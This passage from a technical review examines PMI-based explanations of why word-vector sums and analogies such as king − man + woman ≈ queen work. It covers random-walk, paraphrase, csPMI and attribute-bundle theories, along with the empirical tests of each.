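In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) raise a harder objection, because it concerns the PMI of the text and not the output of a training method. If inner products equal PMI, each non-zero eigenvalue of the PMI matrix measures how widely the word vectors spread along one direction. Perfectly isotropic vectors spread equally in all directions, so the matrix should have d identical non-zero eigenvalues. In the paper's Wikipedia data, the eigenvalues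 vary widely.

Even the vectors of Arora and colleagues are not perfectly isotropic. Their singular values, which are the square roots of the spreads along the principal directions, had a quadratic mean of 34.3 and a minimum of 11, so the spread in the narrowest direction was about a tenth of the average. For CBOW it was about a hundredth. Arora and colleagues treat such ratios as small constants, which is enough for their proofs, but the spectrum is far from flat.

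A modified model from Arora and colleagues' work on word senses partly resolves the objection. It lets the discourse vector follow a Gaussian distribution whose variance can differ by direction. Some topics then account for more of the variation in text than others, and the eigenvalues can differ. The argument for adding vectors relies mainly on the Gaussian shape, so it does not require equal eigenvalues. The modified model still assumes that the word vectors are somewhat isotropic.

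### One vector for each word

If each word has only one vector, the PMI matrix must be positive semidefinite, a condition that "Hong" and "Kong" violate. The 2015 version of the paper assumed that the PMI matrix is close to a positive semidefinite one, and Ma acknowledges in the slides that it need not be positive semidefinite. Allen objects that SGNS and GloVe, which the model is supposed to explain, learn two vectors for each word.

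The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of formula. Suppose that any two adjacent words are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Then it follows that

p(Hong, Kong)² ≤ p(Hong, Hong) × p(Kong, Kong)

In English, "Hong Kong" is common, while "Hong Hong" and "Kong Kong" hardly occur. A shared topic cannot produce this pattern, which comes from word order and fixed phrases. Frandsen and Ge later extended the model to include syntax.

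Wider windows reduce the problem. An article about Hong Kong repeats the name, so "Hong" often occurs within ten words of another "Hong". Allen and colleagues also found in their experiments that forcing each word to have a single vector lowered accuracy on analogies only slightly. The model therefore describes association by topic much better than how words form phrases.

### Whether additivity is derived or assumed

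The interpretation of a sum of word vectors as a topic follows almost immediately from the assumptions. If each word's probability depends on the exponential of the inner product between its vector and the discourse vector, and words are independent given the discourse vector, then evidence from several words combines by adding their vectors. A different function in place of the exponential would give a different rule. Isotropy only makes the normalising sum constant, which keeps the rule simple.

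The PMI equation is a real result, because the assumptions do not involve PMI. Levy and Goldberg's derivation needs about as many dimensions as there are words, but Arora and colleagues show that a few hundred can be enough if the text has the right structure. The model also implies that the dependence between two words cancels, although this relies heavily on the Gaussian average.

The model does not explain why "king" lies near the sum of "royal" and "man", because it draws the direction of every word vector at random and independently of the others. If real vectors were like this, with 300 dimensions and 68,430 words, the closest word to a sum, apart from the two words added, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.25 with it and would be related to them in meaning only by chance. The weaker assumptions allow related words to have related vectors, but they do not specify which words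 should be related or how.

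## Subtraction and analogies

In the best-known example of arithmetic with word vectors, the vector closest to king − man + woman is usually that of "queen", once the three words in the query are excluded. The PMI explanation extends to such analogies and requires weaker conditions for them than for plain sums, because some of the errors cancel.

### The ratio condition

Pennington and colleagues, who had compared "ice" and "steam" through ratios of probabilities, applied the same idea to analogies. They proposed that "queen" is the answer because, for every context word c,

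p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ≈ p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

In *RAND-WALK*, a version of their random-walk paper, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) explain why this is plausible. Both ratios should be close to 1 for words that have little to do with gender, such as "walks" and "food". They should be above 1 for "he" and "Henry", and below 1 for "she", "dress" and "Elizabeth".

Dividing the top and bottom of each ratio by p(c) changes nothing, and taking logarithms then gives

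PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) ≈ PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c)

The PMI vectors of the four words therefore form a parallelogram. In the example with four context words, let "woman" have the opposite preferences to "man", and let "queen" combine "royal" and "woman":

| Context word | Ratio for "king" | Ratio for "queen" | King ÷ queen | Man ÷ woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duke | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |
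| tiara | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1/3 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 |
| beard | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |
| saucepan | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 |

The ratio condition can also hold when "king" is not the conjunction of "royal" and "man". For example, "king" and "queen" are both chess pieces, so "pawn" probably occurs near each of them much more often than we would predict from "royal", "man" and "woman". This makes royal + man a worse approximation of the vector for "king", but if "pawn" is equally frequent near "king" and "queen", it does not affect their ratio. The condition also doesn't require words to be independent, and it depends only on how often each of the four words occurs with each context word.

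In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) prove that if SGNS reproduces shifted PMI perfectly and the context vectors span the space, four word vectors form a parallelogram if and only if the two ratios are equal for every context word. The effect does not require compression. Allen notes that Levy and Goldberg solved many analogies with long, uncompressed vectors of positive PMI values.

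### How noise averages out

Real words satisfy the ratio condition only roughly, and trained vectors only approximate PMI. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, the average error in PMI was 17%. The search for "queen" depends on six inner products between word vectors, and the gap between the best answer and the second best is typically smaller than the error. Arora and colleagues therefore had to explain why the search still works despite these errors.

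For two words a and b that stand in a given relation, such as male and female, they write

log [ p(c | a) / p(c | b) ] = r_c + noise

where r_c is the same for all pairs with that relation. In the random-walk model, the left-hand side is approximately (v_a − v_b) · v_c / d. Every context word supplies one such equation, which makes 68,430 equations in their vocabulary, but v_a − v_b has only a few hundred unknown entries. Solving for it by least squares averages the noise over all the equations. If the noise has no preferred direction, the solution reduces it by a factor of about √(d/n) relative to the shared pattern, for n words and d dimensions. With 300 dimensions, that is about a fifteenth.

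The factor grows with the number of dimensions, and Arora and colleagues use this to explain why vectors with fewer dimensions work better for solving analogies. They reject the usual explanation, that smaller models generalise better, because the models are never trained on analogies, so there is no reason to expect them to generalise to analogies.

The weak point is the assumption that the noise is unrelated to the word vectors. For example, "queen" is also the name of a rock band, so "album", "guitar" and "concert" appear near it more often than the ratio condition predicts. Because the vectors of these context words point in similar directions, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

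If the theory is right, the differences v_a − v_b for all pairs with the same relation should point in a common direction. To test this, Arora and colleagues computed the main direction of the differences for each relation in a standard test set. The average cosine between a difference and this direction was 0.51. The average cosine with the next most important direction was 0.035, but large positive and negative values cancel in this average, and the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 in most relations.

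If the remainder of each difference is random, a cosine of 0.51 also means that two differences have a cosine of only about 0.51², or 0.26, with each other, which is an angle of 75°. The steps from "woman" to "man" and from "queen" to "king" would then share a component but be far from parallel. When Arora and colleagues replaced the single difference in each question with a direction estimated from many pairs with similar differences, skip-gram's accuracy rose from 70% to as much as 80%. They call this cheating, because the test set repeats each relation many times, but the improvement supports the idea that each difference is a noisy copy of a common direction.

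In a parallelogram, the two difference vectors must have the same direction and the same length. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) requires only the same direction, and argues that training can produce this just by pulling some pairs of vectors together and pushing others apart.

### Moving the subtracted word to the other side

The theory of Allen and Hospedales defines what it means to observe several words together, but not what it means to observe "king" without "man". They avoid the problem by moving the subtracted word to the other side:

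v_queen + v_man ≈ v_king + v_woman

Each side is now a sum, so the question becomes whether the set {queen, man} paraphrases the set {king, woman}. The paraphrase error is

ρ_c = log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ]

Let σ and τ be the dependence terms of {king, woman}, and σ* and τ* those of {queen, man}. The identity for a single word splits the sum of a set's PMI values into log [p(c | W) / p(c)] − σ_c + τ. Writing this out for both sets and subtracting one from the other gives

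PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ_c + (σ_c − σ*_c) − (τ − τ*)

Allen and Hospedales connect this equation with the meaning of an analogy through word transformations. If "king" paraphrases {man, royal}, then adding "royal" transforms "man" into "king". More generally, x transforms into y if we can add some words to x and others to y so that the two resulting sets paraphrase each other. The transformation adds the words joined to x and subtracts those joined to y. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" means that the same additions and subtractions transform "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". By their analogy theorem, the vector of "queen" then equals v_king − v_man + v_woman, apart from paraphrase and dependence errors.

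Words that express a relation may be hard to find, but the definition doesn't require them. Adding "king" and subtracting "man" always transforms "man" into "king", because both sets are then {man, king}. The same change transforms "woman" into "queen" if {woman, king} paraphrases {queen, man}, so the analogy depends only on this paraphrase. The paraphrase is odd, since nobody would use "queen" and "man" to mean "king" and "woman". Allen and Hospedales accept that such sets may have no intuitive meaning.

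### Why more errors cancel than in a sum

A plain sum of two SGNS vectors contains the shift twice, one more time than a single word's vector does. The expression v_king − v_man + v_woman adds the shift twice and subtracts it once, so it contains the shift once, as v_queen does. The extra term from the noise exponent of 0.75 cancels in the same way. This helps explain why raw SGNS vectors do well on analogies, whereas centring more than doubled their score on word sums in tests by Naito and colleagues.

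Dependence errors are also more likely to cancel in an analogy than in a plain sum. In a plain sum, only the single number τ can offset the entries of σ, which vary across context words. An analogy has two sets of entries, which can offset each other. Suppose that "king" and "woman" occur together unusually often near "wedding", and that "queen" and "man" do as well. The two extra terms then cancel at "wedding", even if neither pair has this tendency near other context words.

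Allen and Hospedales prove that the errors can cancel, using the trivial analogy "man is to king as man is to king". "Man" and "king" depend on each other, but both sides contain the same two words, so the net error is zero. The example doesn't show that errors cancel in analogies between different words.

### Co-occurrence shifted PMI

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another theory, based on distances between word vectors. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI) of two words as

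csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) p(y | x) ]

The csPMI of two words x and y is the logarithm of the product of two probabilities, that of finding y near x and that of finding x near y. In the invented corpus of 1,000,000 pairs, "throne" makes up 1% of the words near "royal", and "royal" makes up 4% of those near "throne", so their csPMI is log(0.01 × 0.04) = log 0.0004, or −7.8.

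To connect csPMI with distance, they assume that SGNS reproduces shifted PMI exactly and that every context vector is the word's target vector multiplied by the same positive number λ. The squared distance between two words then depends on three PMI values:

λ |v_x − v_y|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

They also assume that every word has the same probability ρ of occurring again near itself. PMI(x, x) is then log ρ − log p(x), and the right-hand side simplifies to 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y). Words with a high csPMI are therefore close together.

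Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so if the analogy holds exactly, "king" and "queen" must have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" must have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman". According to the theorem, the converse is also true if the four word vectors lie in one plane.

Allen and Hospedales objected to the 2018 preprint because, in more than two dimensions, equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram. For instance, folding a parallelogram along a diagonal does not change the length of any side. Fournier and Dunbar note that the paper published in 2019 requires the four words to be coplanar. This condition answers the objection as stated.

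The added condition is still not enough. If "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (3, 1), "king" at (1, 1) and "queen" at (4, 0), all four points lie in a plane and the opposite sides are equal, at √10 and √2. Yet king − man + woman is (4, 2), not (4, 0), because two of the sides cross. Comparing the sides with the diagonals, which run from "king" to "woman" and from "man" to "queen", rules this out. Four points form a parallelogram, in any number of dimensions, if the squared lengths of the four sides have the same sum as those of the two diagonals. With this condition, coplanarity is unnecessary.

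Allen accepts that the published version has the coplanarity condition but objects that it assumes much of what a theory of analogies has to explain, which is why the PMI vectors of four words should lie in a plane. Allen also objects that words differ in how often they recur near themselves, and that context vectors could be proportional to target vectors only if the PMI matrix were positive semidefinite, which it is not for real text.

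### Sums and the rarer word

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply their theory to plain sums as well. The distance from v_x + v_y to v_x is the length of v_y, and the distance to v_y is the length of v_x. The sum therefore lies closer to the word with the longer vector. Their assumptions give the length as

λ |v_w|² = log ρ − log p(w) − log k

so rarer words have longer vectors. The sum of "the" and "apple" should lie closer to "apple". They conclude that addition automatically gives less weight to the more frequent word, as sentence-embedding methods do on purpose.

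The formula fails for the words it is supposed to weaken. A squared length can't be negative, so the formula holds only if every word is at least k times as frequent near itself as it is overall. "The" makes up about 5.9% of text, so with k = 5 it would have to make up about 30% of the words around "the". Measurements by Oyama and colleagues support the conclusion better, since they found that uninformative words have short SGNS vectors. But this automatic effect doesn't replace deliberate weighting, since weighted averages beat plain ones in tests by Karipbayeva and colleagues. Ethayarajh and colleagues couldn't test the claim directly, because the sum of two vectors is not a word and has no co-occurrence counts.

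They did test two other predictions on Wikipedia. For randomly chosen pairs of words, the correlation between negative csPMI and squared distance was 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. They also measured how much csPMI varies among the word pairs in each of 14 relations. If all pairs form exact parallelograms, it should not vary at all. Six of the relations show the pattern:

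| Relation | Median co-occurrences of a pair | Variance of csPMI | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95.4% |
| Plurals | 342.5 | 0.59 | 87.7% |
| Past tenses | 444 | 1.02 | 65.1% |
| Family | 1,855 | 2.90 | 83.6% |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.00 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9.2% |

Over all 14 relations, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70. Excluding currencies weakens it to −0.57. Rare pairs could produce such a correlation even if the theory were wrong, because small counts make csPMI erratic and leave SGNS with little information. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the failure on currencies to low counts, and they found that the error in fitting PMI is larger for rarer pairs.

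### Fournier and Dunbar's test

Fournier and Dunbar tested whether text contains the paraphrases that Allen and Hospedales's explanation requires. They used the text8 corpus and BATS, a set of analogy questions that covers word endings, word formation, and lexical and factual relations. To stay close to the theory, they trained SGNS with one random pair for each real pair, a noise exponent of 1, no deletion of frequent words, and 500 dimensions.

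They first checked the assumption that embeddings are a linear projection of PMI vectors. For the 10,000 most frequent words, they compared each trained vector with its least-squares prediction from PMI, after replacing infinite PMI values with 0. The correlation averaged 0.64 and was 0.83 for "king". They concluded that the relation might be linear enough for the theory.

They then computed the error terms for analogies whose pairs of words occurred together in the corpus, such as {king, woman} and {queen, man}. Across 30 categories, the average length of the paraphrase error ranged from 97 to 432. The combined dependence terms were longer in every category, ranging from 514 to 1,302, so the cancellation that Allen and Hospedales hoped for did not appear in these data. But the lengths depend heavily on missing counts. Where a count is missing, an entry of 34.5 stands in for an infinite logarithm,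 and about 900 such entries would be enough to produce an error of length 1,032, the total for one category.

The main test ranked all 100 million ordered pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by their closeness to a pair such as {king, woman}. If small paraphrase errors explain why "queen" is the answer, {queen, man} should rank near the top. In most categories, however, the correct pair had an average rank between 1 million and 13 million. The best average was 727,000 and the worst was 52 million. Ranks remained very poor when Fournier and Dunbar considered only pairs that shared a word with the correct one. They concluded that paraphrases do not explain success on analogies.

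The ranks are worse than they would be with complete counts. To make the calculation manageable, Fournier and Dunbar kept only positive values, so a pair's vector has zeros wherever they saw no association. (The formula they print is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so they presumably divided by the pair's overall probability first.) Suppose that {king, woman} and {queen, man} each have 100 non-zero entries of 5, and that the counts are so sparse that none of these entries are for the same context words. The two vectors are then 71 apart. A pair with only five non-zero entries of 5, also for different context words, is 51 from {king, woman} and ranks as closer, regardless of its meaning. The test therefore shows that paraphrases measured in the training text do not explain the analogies, but it does not rule out that the words would paraphrase each other in unlimited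 text.

In his thesis, Allen does not list Fournier and Dunbar's paper among the follow-up work on the theory, but he acknowledges that sparse counts make the error terms hard to compute. He also concedes that the theory does not explain why accuracy varies so much between types of relation, and that some analogies may not fit the definition based on word transformations.

### When a true identity does not explain

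Like the identity for sums, the equation behind the analogy theorem holds for any words, so no data could contradict it. The total error for a word is by definition the gap between the query and the word's vector. When Allen and Hospedales plot the errors for king − man + woman and observe that their total is smallest for "queen", they are therefore restating that "queen" is the nearest word. For paraphrase to explain the result, the paraphrase error would have to be small for "queen" in particular. Fournier and Dunbar tested that claim.

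There is also reason to doubt that paraphrase could be the cause. As with sums, the total error does not depend on how often "king" occurs with "woman", or "queen" with "man". If two corpora had the same counts for every pair of target and context words but different counts for triples, SGNS would have the same optimum for both and would solve the same analogies, although {queen, man} might paraphrase {king, woman} in only one.

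The ratio condition avoids this difficulty because it uses only pairs. It directly specifies what must be true of the text for the PMI vectors to form a parallelogram, but it doesn't explain why English should meet the condition. Theories that treat words as bundles of attributes are attempts to explain this.

### What analogy scores measure

High analogy scores are weaker evidence for parallelograms than they appear. In the standard test, a program searches for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to v_king − v_man + v_woman, excluding "king", "man" and "woman". Allen reports that this exclusion is essential to finding the right answer. It can also rule out a valid answer, such as "doctor" in "man is to doctor as woman is to ...".

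The program can also score points on the test just because the correct answer is close to the words in the question. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and "year" and "years" have a cosine of 0.7, as do "dog" and "dogs". Suppose also that the difference dogs − dog is at right angles to both "year" and "years", so it contains no information about how to form the plural of "year". The query year + dogs − dog still has a cosine of 0.55 with "years". Its cosine with "year" is higher, at 0.79, but the test excludes "year". Unless another word is closer than "years", the program answers "years" and scores a point, even though the vectors do not encode the relation being tested.

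Fournier and Dunbar summarise several studies that found this problem. Scores depend on the direction of the differences, but also on how similar the words in each pair are and how closely whole groups of words, such as "king", "queen" and "prince", cluster in one region of the space.

Closeness is only part of the explanation, though. Allen describes a comparison by Tal Linzen in which the full query beat simpler ones, including a search for the word nearest to the third word alone, for every type of relation, though by varying amounts. Fournier and Dunbar cite earlier work with other measures, which found that differences for the same relation are more parallel than those of unmatched pairs, but closer to perpendicular than to parallel. This agrees with the angle of about 75° implied by the measurements of Arora and colleagues.

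## Words as bundles of attributes

The derivations so far show what follows if the logarithms of probability ratios add, but not why they should add in English. Korchinski and colleagues propose an explanation that treats a word as a bundle of attributes, such as royal or common and male or female. They assume that each attribute affects which words appear nearby independently of the other attributes. Under this assumption, the ratios inside PMI are products with one factor per attribute, so their logarithms are sums.

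### From products to sums

Each attribute has two values, +1 and −1. Royalty is +1 for royal words and −1 for non-royal ones, and gender is +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. "King" is then (+1, +1), "queen" (+1, −1), "man" (−1, +1) and "woman" (−1, −1). In the simplest version of the model, both values of an attribute are equally frequent. Two words with the same value occur together 1 + s times as often as they would by chance, and two words with opposite values 1 − s times as often. The strength s is between 0 and 1 and can differ between attributes.

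Independence means that the factors for different attributes multiply. If w has the values a₁ and a₂, and the context word c has b₁ and b₂, then

p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) = (1 + s₁a₁b₁) (1 + s₂a₂b₂)

because a₁b₁ is +1 when the values match and −1 when they differ. With both strengths at 0.5, "king" has a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 with the royal, male word "duke" and 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 with the royal, female word "tiara". These are the ratios for "king" in the running example with four context words.

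Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of two terms. Each term can take only two values, since ab is either +1 or −1, and a straight line passes through any two points. So we can write

log(1 + s a b) = δ + γ a b

with δ = ½ log(1 − s²) and γ = ½ log[(1 + s) / (1 − s)]. For s = 0.5, δ is −0.14 and γ is 0.55. The PMI of the two words is therefore

PMI(w, c) = (δ₁ + δ₂) + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂

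The last two terms are the inner product of (√γ₁ a₁, √γ₂ a₂) with (√γ₁ b₁, √γ₂ b₂). One more coordinate, with the same value for every word, gives the constant term. Because the constant is negative, this coordinate must have opposite signs in the target and context vectors, as the shift in SGNS also requires.

The embeddings are thus affine in the attributes: each coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of attribute values. Analogies follow from this, since king − man + woman has the attributes (1, 1) − (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (1, −1), the same as "queen", and contains the constant once, as "queen" does. The ratio condition for analogies also holds exactly, because changing one attribute multiplies a word's ratios by factors that do not depend on its other attributes.

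### Why the logarithm does better than the ratio

With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, but the PMI matrix has rank at most d + 1, with one dimension for each attribute and one for the constant. Eight attributes give 256 words, whose PMI vectors fit into nine dimensions without error. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives a matching bound for image models. Representing k concepts with n values each requires at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, which is k + 1 when every concept has two values.

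The matrix of raw ratios does not compress as well. Multiplying out the two factors gives

1 + s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + s₁s₂a₁a₂b₁b₂

The last term needs a separate coordinate, proportional to a₁a₂. This product is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man", so in that coordinate king − man + woman equals 3, while "queen" has −1. With d attributes, each combination of attributes has such a term, and the rank can reach 2^d.

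*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a formula for the cosine between the two steps that change an attribute. It is (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν is the spread of the words along the interaction divided by their spread along the attribute itself. For royalty in the raw ratio matrix, ν is s₁s₂ / s₁ = s₂. At a strength of 0.5, the steps from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" have a cosine of 1/3, an angle of 71°. In the PMI matrix, they are exactly parallel.

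A low-dimensional embedding can include interactions even though they are weaker than the attributes they come from, because an interaction between two strong attributes can be stronger than a third, weak attribute. If three attributes have strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the interaction of the first two has a strength of 0.72, so any embedding with room for the third attribute also includes this interaction.

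Freyaldenhoven's topic model led to the opposite conclusion because the contributions of topics to the ratio add, whereas those of attributes multiply. The PMI explanation of sums therefore depends on text being more like a combination of attributes than a mixture of topics.

Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia by building vectors for 10,000 words from the ratio matrix and from its logarithm, and trying both on 19,544 analogies. The logarithm gave higher accuracy, which levelled off as they added dimensions. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they added 0.01 to every ratio, so no entry could fall below −4.6. This floor probably matters, since Karkada and colleagues found that the accuracy of factorised PMI depends heavily on how one treats negative values. In simulated text with eight attributes, the logarithm reached 100% accuracy with eight dimensions, whatever the attributes'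 strengths. Unequal strengths also produce the widely varying eigenvalues of real PMI matrices, which a model with isotropic vectors does not produce.

### Noise and missing words

Real PMI values deviate from any such formula. Korchinski and colleagues added independent random noise to every entry of the matrix and compared the eigenvalues of the noise with those of the attributes. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the largest eigenvalue of the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 256 words, an attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of about 141, and the largest eigenvalue of noise with a standard deviation of 1 is about 32. A larger vocabulary widens the gap, because every word that expresses an attribute adds evidence about it.

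Dimensions beyond the attributes capture only noise. In the model, analogies fail when the number of dimensions approaches the square root of the vocabulary size divided by the standard deviation of the noise. This is a second reason, besides the one Arora and colleagues gave, why fewer dimensions can work better. Both arguments assume unstructured noise, but this assumption is false for words with several meanings, such as "bank". Korchinski and colleagues list such words as a limitation.

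The model also assumes that every combination of attributes is a word, which is false. To check how much this matters, Korchinski and colleagues took 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 combinations and added mild noise. This left only about 2% of the matrix, but accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions.

Gaps in a real vocabulary are systematic. For example, few words for furniture have a gender. Such gaps would make some attributes correlated, so a leading direction could mix several of them. But they would not harm the vector arithmetic if the embedding kept all d + 1 dimensions, because the formula for the remaining pairs of words would be unchanged.

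### Removing the pairs that show the relation

If an attribute affects how a word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary, the vectors should capture a relation even without sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this before the attribute model existed. They trained 300-dimensional CBOW vectors on 80% of a web corpus of 3 billion words. For each relation, they replaced every sentence that contained both words of a pair with two new sentences, each containing one of the words, to keep word frequencies about the same. In a stricter version, they replaced every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, such as "king" and "woman".

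| Relation | Full corpus | Pairs replaced | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationalities | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| World capitals | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Names and occupations | 45.1% | 42.1% | 34.9% |

Average accuracy over the six relations from the standard test set fell from 51.9% to 43.9%, and to 42.7% in the stricter version. Direct co-occurrence clearly helps with capitals, where accuracy fell by a third, but most of the structure does not come from it. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode features of each word separately. "Madrid" would still occur near words about government buildings and European cities even if it never occurred near "Spain".

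The stricter version removes every sentence in which "king" occurs with "woman" or "queen" with "man", the joint occurrences needed to measure whether {queen, man} paraphrases {king, woman}. Accuracy on family words was still 72.9%, so the analogies cannot depend on such occurrences in the training text.

The attribute model predicts this robustness. With eight attributes, deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes 256 of the 65,536 entries in the matrix, or 0.4%. This barely moves the leading directions. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries of their Wikipedia matrix to zero, accuracy fell only slightly.

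### What the model implies for plain sums

Korchinski and colleagues tested only analogies, in which every attribute is added and subtracted in balance. A plain sum has no such balance, and the coding of the attributes then becomes important. "King" is (+1, +1), but the sum of "royal" and "man" depends on what "royal" implies about gender and "man" about royalty:

| "royal" | "man" | Sum |
|---|---|---|
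| (+1, +1), male | (−1, +1), common | (0, +2) |
| (+1, −1), female | (−1, +1), common | (0, 0) |
| (+1, 0), neutral | (−1, +1), common | (0, +1) |
| (+1, 0), neutral | (0, +1), neutral | (+1, +1) |

Only the last row gives "king". In the third row, the sum lies halfway between "man" and "king", with a cosine of 0.71 to each if both attributes are equally strong. A search that excludes the added words would return "king" even though the sum removes the commonness of "man" and adds no royalty.

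If all values are +1 or −1, the sum of two words is 2 or −2 for attributes on which they agree and 0 for the rest. In this "or" reading of addition, every word with the shared values is equally close to the sum, including the two words added.

The "and" reading needs words that are neutral on some attributes. In an appendix, Korchinski and colleagues add a third value, 0, for words that do not express an attribute. Suppose first that a neutral word occurs equally readily with both values, so its factor for that attribute is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Then

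PMI(royal, c) = log(1 + s₁b₁)

PMI(man, c) = log(1 + s₂b₂)

and their sum is exactly the PMI of "king" with c. The running example worked because it gave "royal" no preference between male and female context words, and "man" none between royal and common ones.

The factors for neutral words need not be exactly 1. The appendix uses a parameter f for the tendency of neutral words to occur together. The factor is 1 + 2f for two neutral words and 1 − f for a neutral word with one that expresses the attribute. At f = 0.1, the sum of "royal" and "man" is 0.21 too low for context words that express both attributes and 0.36 too high for those that express neither. The error for each context word equals its PMI with a word neutral on every attribute, so subtracting that neutral word's vector corrects the sum. Frequency-weighted centring, which removes the shift from SGNS sums, also approximates this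 correction because it moves the origin close to the neutral word's vector.

So two words add to their conjunction if they express no attribute in common. "Czech" and "currency" meet this condition well, since "Czech" expresses a nationality and "currency" a kind of thing. Two nouns such as "computer" and "phone" do not meet it, because both have values for most of the same attributes.

### Seasons, maps and hierarchies

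Some attributes are continuous. Karkada and colleagues found in 2026 that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a peak at some time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is p(i) multiplied by 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words are independent once the time is known, averaging over the year gives

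PMI(i, j) = log[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on how far apart the peaks are. The leading directions of such a matrix are a cosine and a sine with a period of one year, so the months lie on a circle. For historical years, which do not repeat, the same approach predicts an open curve, and for US states it predicts a rough map.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted all co-occurrences between months, then built vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the seasons to place the months. Using fewer dimensions than words helps recover the missing information in this case, because with as many dimensions as words, the inner products would reproduce the deleted entries.

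Adding month vectors that lie on a circle is like averaging them. If only the first two directions matter, April and August are 120° apart and their sum points to June, while January and July cancel. Nothing can be both April and August, so the sum of two values of one continuous attribute can't be read as a conjunction, and the same is true of "male" and "female". The sum of a month and a word that has no season could still be read that way.

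In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the approach to taxonomies. They find that normalised co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. They derive from this that the leading directions separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and later directions separate finer branches, such as birds from fish.

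Both studies found similar geometry in language models. Nava and Wyart's predictions matched the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google language model, much better than when the words were shuffled. Karkada and colleagues found circles, curves and maps inside larger models. These results suggest that pair statistics still shape the vectors of systems trained on much more than pairs. But the proofs cover only word embeddings, and a language model can also adjust a word's vector to its context, for example when the surrounding text shows that "May" is a month.

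### Additivity measured in words and sentences

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, measured how well attributes add up to an embedding. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of attributes and of embedding coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlations were well above those for shuffled data, which shows that the embeddings contain information about the attributes. This does not show that a new embedding can be predicted by adding up its attributes.

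Their second test does require addition. They code each attribute as present (1) or absent (0), leave out one item, and use least squares to find a vector for each attribute from the remaining items. They then add the vectors for the left-out item's attributes and compare the sum with that item's real embedding.

For word2vec, Guo and colleagues used 278 words built from a root and several suffixes, such as "weightily", which is weight + y + ly. The average cosine between the predicted and real vectors was 0.44. The reconstruction error was 39.85, compared with 43.91 for the best of the shuffled versions, so knowing the right parts reduced the error by only 9%. They conclude that the parts leave a fair amount of information unexplained. The test is also more lenient than adding word vectors, because least squares can fit any vector for "ly".

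For sentences, they used 2,458 requests to digital assistants, labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre". Hits@5 is the share of cases in which the correct embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction:

| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Hits@5 | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
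| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The scores are not comparable with word2vec's, though they seem far better, because Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, about 27 sentences for each of 90 combinations. Averaging removes most of the variation that the concepts do not explain.

Cosines also mean little without the shuffled baseline. In an untrained BERT model, both the real and the shuffled cosine were 0.99, because all its sentence vectors point in nearly the same direction. Guo and colleagues report that additivity drops in SBERT's last layer, where the real cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled cosine falls more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between them grows from 0.11 to 0.29. Hits@5 falls only from 62% to 59%. The evidence extends additivity to sentence encoders at the level of averaged concepts, but it does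 not show that PMI is the cause.

### From word pairs to next-token prediction

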